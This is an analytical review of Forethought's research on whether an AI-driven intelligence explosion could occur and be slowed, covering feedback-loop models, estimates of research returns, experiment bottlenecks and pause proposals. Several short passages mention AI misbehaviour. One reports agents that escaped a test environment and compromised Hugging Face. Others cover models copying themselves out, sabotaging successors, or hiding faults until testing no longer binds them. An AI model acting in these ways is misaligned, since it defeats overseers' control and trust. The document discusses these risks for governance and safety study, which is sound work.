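# Forethought on whether an AI-driven intelligence explosion can be slowed or governed

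## Forethought's case that automated research would compress a century into a decade

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI helps to build better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

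Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought, a small research nonprofit, in mid-2024. It studies what such a period would bring and how people could prepare for it. MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford and wrote *What We Owe The Future*. Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow, studied philosophy at Cambridge and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Davidson previously worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, and sits on the board of Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI. Daniel Eth co-wrote one Forethought paper with Davidson, on whether automated AI research would be self-reinforcing.

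### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and even mine the raw materials.

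The feedback loops run at different speeds. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, fitting a new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect software to go first, partly because its loop is the fastest. AI companies can also watch their own staff at work and generate the training data themselves, whereas much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice at other firms.

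Forethought estimates that the chance of progress continuing to accelerate is about 50% with the software feedback loop alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with chip production added as well. These estimates leave aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. A weak software loop would therefore make a slower, later explosion more likely, but wouldn't rule one out.

### How fast research effort grows

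*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts a century of progress in a decade. The forecast depends on AI doing the work of human researchers and on the supply of AI continuing to grow at something like recent rates, but not on the software loop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They estimate its growth by multiplying the gains in efficiency and computing power. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022 and about $0.04 by early 2025, roughly a tenfold fall each year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, which is growth of 2,400%. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so they conclude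 that AI effort is growing 600 times faster.

Those figures are from 2025, and the inputs have held up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year, against 4.5 in the paper. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. For the whole stock of chips, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The paper's efficiency figure looks cautious, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

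One newer figure is much lower than 25. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. But this measure seems narrower, because the tenfold figure also counts small new models that match large old ones.

A bigger worry is whether the copies can do enough of the work. The calculation starts at parity, when AI systems can together do "almost all" of the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse considered likely within two decades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper of October 2026, gives a reason to care how much "almost all" leaves out. In its model, research effort is high only when AI is both cheap and able to do most research tasks, because people remain the constraint on the rest. When AI effort is a thousand times human effort, all of it can be fully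 used in the model only if AI can do 99.9% of the tasks. A growing population of AI researchers that still can't do a few tasks would therefore contribute far less than its size suggests.

### What a century in a decade requires

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, and the paper allows for two reasons. One is "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The other is "stepping on toes": researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another. Both enter a standard equation from growth economics:

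$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\lambda$ at 0.75, so a hundred times the research effort makes progress only about thirty times as fast. They set $\beta$ at 2.4, which makes each advance harder than the last.

In the long run, technology in this model grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of effort. When effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, and a "century" of progress means a hundred years at that pace. For technology to grow ten times faster, effort has to grow 40% a year. Effort also has to jump at the start by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, because otherwise the faster pace would take years to build up. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total of about 620, which is the paper's 600-fold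 requirement. This figure is unrelated to the paper's other 600, which is a ratio of growth rates. If effort climbs smoothly with no initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it must roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

They then compare this with two guesses about the decade after parity.

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | no growth | 2x a year (1,000-fold) |
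| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year (10,000-fold) | 5x a year (ten million-fold) |
| Compute for running models | 2x a year (1,000-fold) | 2.5x a year (10,000-fold) |
| AI research effort | 5x a year (ten million-fold) | 25x a year (a hundred trillion-fold) |

The conservative case assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that no software feedback loop takes hold. It still gives a ten million-fold increase and, by the paper's arithmetic, more than three hundred years of progress. A later passage in the paper gives "ten billion-fold" for this case, but the components in the table multiply to ten million. The forecast applies only to a default path on which developers keep scaling AI and nobody reaches a collective agreement to slow down.

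### The objection from experiments

Research requires experiments as well as thinking, and some experiments, such as drug trials in people, can't be rushed. Building laboratories and pilot plants also takes money and time. If the amount of thinking grows a millionfold but the number of laboratories doesn't, the extra thinking should be worth less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection themselves. They accept that these limits would slow progress but deny that they would slow it enough to matter.

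Forethought replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply the decade's progress even if medicine made none. Abundant thinking would also make each experiment more useful, because it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing them. Old data and simulations could replace some experiments. Investment in laboratories would increase, with people doing the manual work under AI direction at first and robots doing it later. AI researchers would also have advantages that no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once. To allow for all the remaining friction, Forethought raises the requirement tenfold, from about 1,000 to 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

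MacAskill and Moorhouse give some basis for the tenfold allowance in a footnote. They split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, give thinking a weight of 0.7 (roughly labour's share of US research spending) and hold the physical inputs fixed. The required initial jump in thinking then rises from 21.5-fold to 80-fold, and the required yearly growth from 40% to 57%, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold over the decade. Solving the same equations exactly for smooth growth gives a higher requirement, around 80,000-fold, but this is still far below ten million, so the reply works within their model.

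The problem is that the model combines thinking and physical inputs in a Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Cobb-Douglas fixes it at 1. If it is below 1, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. Suppose the elasticity were 0.61, the value that *Efficiency vs Capability* uses for a different pair of inputs, human researchers and effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). With the same 0.7 weight and fixed laboratories, even unlimited thinking would then raise research effort only about 6.5-fold, far short of 600-fold. Nobody has measured the elasticity for science as a whole, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. But the size of the AI workforce,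 which takes up most of the paper's argument, may not determine whether a century of progress fits into a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede more in a second footnote than in the main text. The economist Phil Trammell had suggested to them that, as researchers multiply, they run out of work that can be done in parallel and have to wait for one another's results. If progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises yearly technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6%. That exceeds the 15% needed for a tenfold speedup, but narrowly enough that "the case no longer seems clear", and the calculation does not include fishing out. The 19.6% is also only the rate at the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about 10.6%, which adds up to about seventy years of progress rather than a century.

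Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch, has since developed the point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), where he argues that growth models have left out the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work. Two factories make twice as many goods, but two research teams can easily write the same paper, and the second copy is almost worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, cite work suggesting that about half of the apparent toe-stepping among people comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI system.

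The argument from averages has a weakness too, which the paper also acknowledges in a note. When a sector becomes very productive and people don't want much more of what it makes, it shrinks as a share of the economy, as American farming did. So a thousand years of progress in pure mathematics might count for very little in an average weighted by spending.

Developments since 2025 fit an uneven speed-up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects formal and theoretical fields to gain first, because software can check proofs easily, and other fields to gain only once validation becomes easier. In Epoch AI's data, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% acknowledged using a language model. These acknowledgements are weak evidence about the speed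 of research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) grants that AI will do nearly all computer-based science better than people, but concludes that physical evidence, validation and accountable institutions will become the harder limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may be only a minor friction given enough artificial researchers, but it applies that argument only to the thinking part of research.

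Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* is right that there is a gap between two claims. The first, that AI could rapidly improve at AI research, looks plausible on the evidence. The second, that a large supply of brilliant AI workers would produce radical new technology within a couple of years, has been examined much less. It seems reasonable to expect a century's progress in a decade in fields where research can be done entirely on a computer. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's "more likely than not" depends on a substitution rate that they assumed.

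### Grand challenges, and which of them can wait

The case for preparing holds even if progress speeds up by less than a century per decade. A threefold speed-up would still strain institutions, because people and parliaments don't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This is equivalent to history running at its usual speed while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

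Forethought uses the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. AI systems might escape human control. New weapons might appear, including engineered pathogens, insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals. Small groups might seize power or permanently entrench their values. Societies would have to decide what they owe to digital minds that may be conscious, and who owns the resources of space. AI could corrupt public reasoning or greatly improve it. The term also covers opportunities, especially shared material abundance.

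One objection is that people should work only on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If superintelligent AI turns out hostile, no other problem will matter, and if it turns out friendly, it can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs today makes little sense if drug-discovery AI is close, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that preparing for it can wait. But they would start work now in three kinds of case.

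The first is a challenge that arrives before the AI that could handle it. A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the later superintelligence that others might have asked to undo the coup. The second is an opportunity that closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules set precedents. The last major agreement on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner will have no reason to share once the race is over. The third is work that changes how soon superintelligent help arrives, who gets to use it and what kind of advice it gives.

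This argument seems the strongest part of the paper. It requires only that some opportunities to act will pass before AI can help, which could be true even if progress were much slower than the paper's main forecast. The bargain between rivals is the weakest example, since it depends on promises that a future winner could break. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

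### Preparations, and three ways to slow down

Most of their recommendations aim to help people make better decisions in general, since they think nobody can foresee every challenge. They want developers to build AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising on policy, and to settle in advance how a model behaves in a crisis, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. Governments should let civil servants use the best models. Everybody should agree beforehand on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each small step will look unremarkable. Machine learning researchers could organise and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to do it soon, before automation takes away their leverage. The paper also calls for early work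 on the rights of digital minds and on space law. In March 2026 MacAskill and Moorhouse followed up with Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list of projects that people could set up. The first is an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems.

Slowing the explosion is one of these, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ways to do it without a pause. The leading power, such as the United States with its allies, could build a long enough lead to use some of it to proceed more cautiously, and might keep that lead by credibly promising to share the benefits. Governments could also pass rules that make sense anyway, such as mandatory safety tests before release, which would lower the peak speed too. Those rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would favour the countries that ignored them.

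The third route is to start earlier. Faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for improvement when AI takes over the research, so the software loop would run out sooner and the peak would be lower. The reasoning is sound, but the effect looks small. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about thirteen orders of magnitude before it hits physical limits. At the paper's rate of threefold a year, an extra year of algorithmic progress would use up only about half an order of magnitude.

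## Whether AI that improves its own software would set off a runaway acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data alone would make AI progress faster and faster, on a fixed stock of chips. This is a stronger claim than the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, which doesn't need AI research to speed itself up. Eth and Davidson make the case for it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and call them ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Soon after building such a system, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump, though what would happen afterward is disputed.

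Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The parameter r, the returns to software research, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### A worked example

Suppose software equals cumulative research effort raised to the power r, and AI does all the research, so that twice as good software means twice as much research per month. The time each software doubling takes, compared with the one before, is then

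$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, and the AI workforce supplies exactly twice as much, so the pace stays constant. If r is even slightly above or below 1, the change in pace compounds with each doubling.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Ten doublings take, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 times as long |
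| 1.0 | the same time | 10 times as long |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 times as long |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes a month, all ten take about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 9.2 months, so it must stop describing anything real by then. An r of 1 separates a loop that speeds up from one that slows down, but a loop with r slightly below 1 could still make software a thousand times as efficient within a couple of years.

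### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measure efficiency by how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, the computing power needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Translation and game-playing systems improved faster. For language models, Epoch estimates a doubling every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers,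 and they conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort.

The answer is sensitive to these choices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts staff growth at frontier laboratories at about 2.4-fold a year, which is a doubling every 9.7 months. Dividing by Eth and Davidson's six months gives an r of 1.6. Epoch's eight months gives 1.2, and its interval runs from 1.9 down to 0.7. (The staff figures are also more recent than the efficiency figures, so even this is rough.)

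Other estimates also scatter around 1. *Efficiency vs Capability* collects several, including Erdil and colleagues' estimate from computer chess, two by Ho and Whitfill, and the one that Davidson and Tom Houlden used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Estimate of r | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
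| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability* that a single r leaves out a requirement. For an explosion, AI has to need less compute to run and also take over the remaining research tasks, both fast enough. If AI became more capable but no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips would only be spread over more and more work. Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns, 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, are both above the required threshold of 1. But when the simulations account for uncertainty in the inputs, both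 returns exceed 1 in only 49% of them, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### How large the acceleration could be

Davidson and Houlden start their model on the day a company deploys ASARA. They assume it provides thirty AI systems for each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher and thinking thirty times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety.

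Four parameters determine what follows. The initial speed-up makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The returns r lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can then improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily to zero on the way there. The last parameter, p, captures how much additional labour loses its value when researchers work in parallel and compute doesn't grow with them. It enters the formula for doubling times as

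$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

The worked example above assumes p = 1. A smaller p weakens both acceleration and deceleration. At p = 0.3, for instance, ten doublings would take 8.6 times as long as the first doubling if r = 1.2 and 12.8 times as long if r = 0.8, so r would matter much less. Davidson and Houlden treat p as the least important of the four.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. The chances of fitting the same amounts into less than four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent rate, which they attribute half to software and half to compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.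 For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2.

The 60% result doesn't require a runaway acceleration. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring three years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32, which gives equal weight to equal proportional steps, and 60% of draws exceed six. Ten years of overall progress in one year would need a twentyfold speed-up, which 17% of draws exceed. The model's own results are almost the same, at 57% and 18%. The match is partly luck, because acceleration, slowdown and the ceiling all shift individual simulations. Still, the results seem to depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up.

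There is little evidence for that guess. Five researchers surveyed about how much ASARA would speed up AI progress gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI takeoff, thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%. AI 2027 derives a 21-fold speed-up in software progress from that estimate. These researchers know the work well, but none of them has seen a laboratory with 900 times the labour.

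### The October 2026 revision

In *Humans Are Not Chinchillas* (October 2026), Forethought research fellow James Tillman reworked two of the parameters, making the larger change to the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden compared ASARA with the human brain. By one rough estimate, a brain does about $10^{24}$ calculations while it grows up, and they assumed that training ASARA would take about $10^{28}$. That suggested AI could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. Tillman objects that one ASARA system would replace many specialists rather than one person. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people in dozens of research roles with different skills, and it would take perhaps a hundred brains to cover them, so Tillman lowers the range to between zero and four orders of magnitude.

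The title refers to another part of the ceiling, the room for improvement beyond the brain. Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing a training budget between the size of a neural network and the amount of data it learns from. Under this rule, a network should have about twenty tokens of data for each parameter. A brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^{9}$ tokens by the age of 29, at one a second. By the Chinchilla rule, it is far too large for the amount of data it learns from, and a smaller brain that learned from more data over a longer time could be equally clever with a ten-thousandth of the computation. The argument is that evolution couldn't make that trade because people don't live long enough to take in the extra data.

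Tillman replies that evolution could have made a small part of this trade by giving humans smaller brains and more time to learn. If the rule held for brains, the last doubling of human brain size would have added roughly as much intelligence as two more months of learning. The brain uses 20% of the body's oxygen at rest and its size makes childbirth dangerous, so it would be very odd for evolution to double it when a slightly longer childhood would have done. A milder version of the rule avoids this problem but implies that a network the size of a honeybee's brain could match a person after 50,000 years of learning. Tillman therefore expects a gain of at most two orders of magnitude from this source, and probably less than one, where Davidson and Houlden had allowed between one and five. The argument is persuasive against the high figures but gives little evidence about learning methods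 that look nothing like a brain.

Tillman lowers the central value of r from 1.2 to 1.0, with a range from 0.33 to 3.0. The original estimate began with computer vision, where the number of authors doubled every 13 months and the computing power needed for a given result halved every 9 months, for a ratio of about 1.4. But counting vision researchers misses much of the work behind this progress, because many of the advances came from other fields. The Vision Transformer, for example, applied an architecture developed for translation. Tillman calls the new value "somewhat arbitrary".

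Together, the two changes moderately reduce the chance of three years of progress in one year and steeply reduce the chance of ten, mostly because of the lower ceiling. Tillman thinks ten years of progress in one is more likely than the revised model implies, but still somewhat unlikely.

### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection is again that research needs experiments, and AI experiments need computing power that clever software may not replace. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, in their case between research labour and compute. If the elasticity were 0.61, as in the earlier illustration, and labour and compute counted equally, a 900-fold increase in labour would raise research input less than threefold, compared with thirtyfold at an elasticity of 1. Further labour would add almost nothing, and the loop would stall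 whatever the historical value of r.

Evidence on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is poor. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't settle this, because the model behind it covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, then labour and experiments grow together, and it hardly matters how well one can replace the other. This argument works if small experiments reliably predict results in large systems. Tillman doubts that they always do. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tillman and Davidson discuss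 breakthroughs that are useful only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network at a time. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments might discard such ideas. A frontier-scale test takes up a large share of a company's chips however efficient the algorithms become, because the scale of frontier systems grows as algorithms improve.

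A newer development could ease the shortage of computing power. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, Tillman argues that some models' results now keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they used on any single task in training. A company could then concentrate enormous effort on one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm. But this would use the same chips as the experiments, so it would ease the shortage only if the chips were more useful for thinking than for experiments.

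AI companies have the data that could settle this, and Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for publishing it. Until that happens, the compute objection is a good reason to doubt that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude. It is a weaker reason to doubt an initial speed-up, because the researchers who guessed at that speed-up knew that compute was scarce.

### Retraining and data

Training a frontier model from scratch takes months, so a loop that requires retraining for each generation can't run away in weeks. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. Cutting a three-month run to three days would take a thirtyfold gain, or about five doublings. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which AI developers use part of their progress this way, and their main conclusions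 held. Retraining seems to delay the acceleration and use up some of the available improvement, which matters more if Tillman is right about the ceiling, because less improvement would then be available.

Another objection is that AI needs vast amounts of data to learn each new job, and that collecting it would take years. In a reply for Forethought, Davidson says that AI already superhuman at AI research would invent an algorithm that learned from as few examples as a person does, and that people could gather those examples in a few months. This is a fair answer about how AI would spread from research to the rest of the economy, but it can't show that the explosion would start, because it assumes that AI is already superhuman at research.

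### Guesswork and the meaning of "intelligence"

Numbers such as "60%" can make guesses look like measurements. Davidson and Houlden agree with much of this criticism. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, write "garbage in, garbage out", and say that nobody should trust the exact figures. Their roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows directly from the range they chose for r, since 58% of draws from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 are above 1. Tillman's range, with the same type of distribution, gives 50%. Neither figure is a finding about AI, and their closeness to Tadepalli's 49% shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The model's structure is still useful because it shows which quantities somebody would need to measure.

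The singularity hypothesis, in its usual form, is that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Philosophers object that doubling software efficiency isn't the same as doubling intelligence. If each step up in intelligence takes many more doublings than the last, efficiency could grow quickly while intelligence rose slowly. They also argue that most processes that grow quickly run into limits, so anyone who expects this growth to continue through many orders of magnitude needs to offer more evidence than an extended trend line.

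Davidson and Houlden's model has a ceiling on growth, but they assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has recently. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Tillman thinks the model could instead underestimate progress, because gains in the quality of thought may matter far more than gains in the number of thinkers, and the model handles quality only by ad hoc adjustments. The philosophical objection is strong against predictions of godlike machines within weeks, but weaker against a prediction of three years of progress in one year. That prediction requires the recent relationship between effective compute and capability to last for only another thousand-fold increase in effective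 compute.

### How close full automation is

All of this assumes ASARA, which doesn't exist yet. AI companies report that using AI has sped up their research, but each publishes different statistics, and Tadepalli points out that these may not be the ones that matter most. Tadepalli also cites a catalogue of Anthropic's model research by Favaro and Wright, who divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far it had been automated. But they published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks still need people.

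Outsiders can track the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI, but some missing abilities may have little to do with length. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

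Ege Erdil, whose work with colleagues on chess produced the lowest central value of r in the table above, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted in November, Erdil put the chance at around 20% that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that either one was high enough to call for a plan.

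## Whether progress can be slowed or paused when AI research becomes automated

Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper on the software feedback loop proposed safeguards that AI companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. Companies would measure how fast their software was improving and share the figures with trusted outsiders. Before training or releasing a model, they would test how much AI research it could do by itself. They would also track how much AI was speeding up their staff's work. Most proposals for governing AI rely on measuring computing power, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make those measurements outdated.

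Companies would then promise not to build systems that sped up software progress beyond a set limit, such as five times the recent pace, until they had protections. Their security would have to stop state hackers and any AI system trying to copy itself to outside computers. Their monitoring would have to prevent a misaligned model from sabotaging its successors, and outsiders would have to approve the most important decisions.

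The fivefold figure is only an example, but it shows why watching for acceleration isn't enough. In Davidson and Houlden's model, about two-thirds of the draws for the initial speed-up from ASARA exceed five, so a company that waited to observe a fivefold pace might already have automated its research. The tests before training matter more because they can give a warning while the company can still postpone that automation.

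### A one-month pause and a convention

In January 2026, MacAskill sketched a plan for governments in a working note on a line of research he didn't plan to pursue further.

The plan starts by defining the point at which the intelligence explosion begins. A panel of leading experts would decide when that point has been reached, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, and before one country is so far ahead that other countries' threats no longer work. Those threats include stealing its models, refusing to sell it essential equipment and even nuclear retaliation. But he also wants the threshold to come late enough that politicians can see the explosion approaching.

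The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed, and would hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal models or do anything similarly aggressive. The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have few rules today, including further AI development, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say.

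MacAskill would pause then rather than earlier because he thinks extra time for deliberation would be most valuable at that point. Delegates would know more about what was coming and would have better AI to help them. More leaders would take the danger seriously, and a declared threshold would turn a gradual acceleration into an event that politicians could act on. MacAskill calls regulating each issue as soon as possible the most compelling alternative. He thinks a planned convention would encourage such work, since people often draft most of a constitution well before the convention meets. This early drafting is also the best answer to the worry that nobody can negotiate a treaty in a month.

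MacAskill argues that the United States would have reason to pause even if it were winning, because a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Political leaders might also fear an upheaval that could remove them from power. This is a reasonable case for a month-long pause. But if the United States then resumed at full speed, its rivals would have the same reasons to attack as before, so the incentive to pause depends on treaties that still bind the United States afterward.

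MacAskill is least convincing about those treaties. He says the United States might keep to them voluntarily, or they could include guarantees, such as a rule that further AI development must go through an international collaboration. Voluntary compliance is only a hope. Guarantees could work, but they would give other countries far more power than the rest of the plan does, and he rejects a more generous plan as much less politically feasible.

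A narrow lead is another problem. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead and accepts that the plan might fail otherwise. For now, the leader looks able to give up a month. Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), describes China as well behind the United States in both compute and its ability to advance algorithms. I worry less that theft would shorten the lead than that it would erase it, but that risk exists without a pause too.

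A very fast takeoff could be over before the delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks an explosion lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely, and suggests that countries could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the threshold is crossed. Davidson and Houlden's results suggest there would be time for this, since even their faster scenarios mostly unfold over months. But an expert panel needs time to meet and argue, so an automatic pause would require either a measurement to trigger it or a panel that sits continuously with access to the companies' internal data.

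Short pauses do happen. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MacAskill's plan, however, needs a government to stop every company before an accident happens.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer slowdown. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

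Kokotajlo defends the plan in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan is a deal that would ban rapid intelligence explosions and require companies to publish how they train their models, along with live logs from their research data centres, but not customers' conversations. Rival companies and foreign governments could then spot dangerous work quickly, and those who are behind could catch up. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause AI development at systems that outperform top human experts, and vast numbers of these systems would work on alignment.

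Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough for this work. A misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on testing to find them. They might also have to stop and restart a training run several times on the way to superintelligence.

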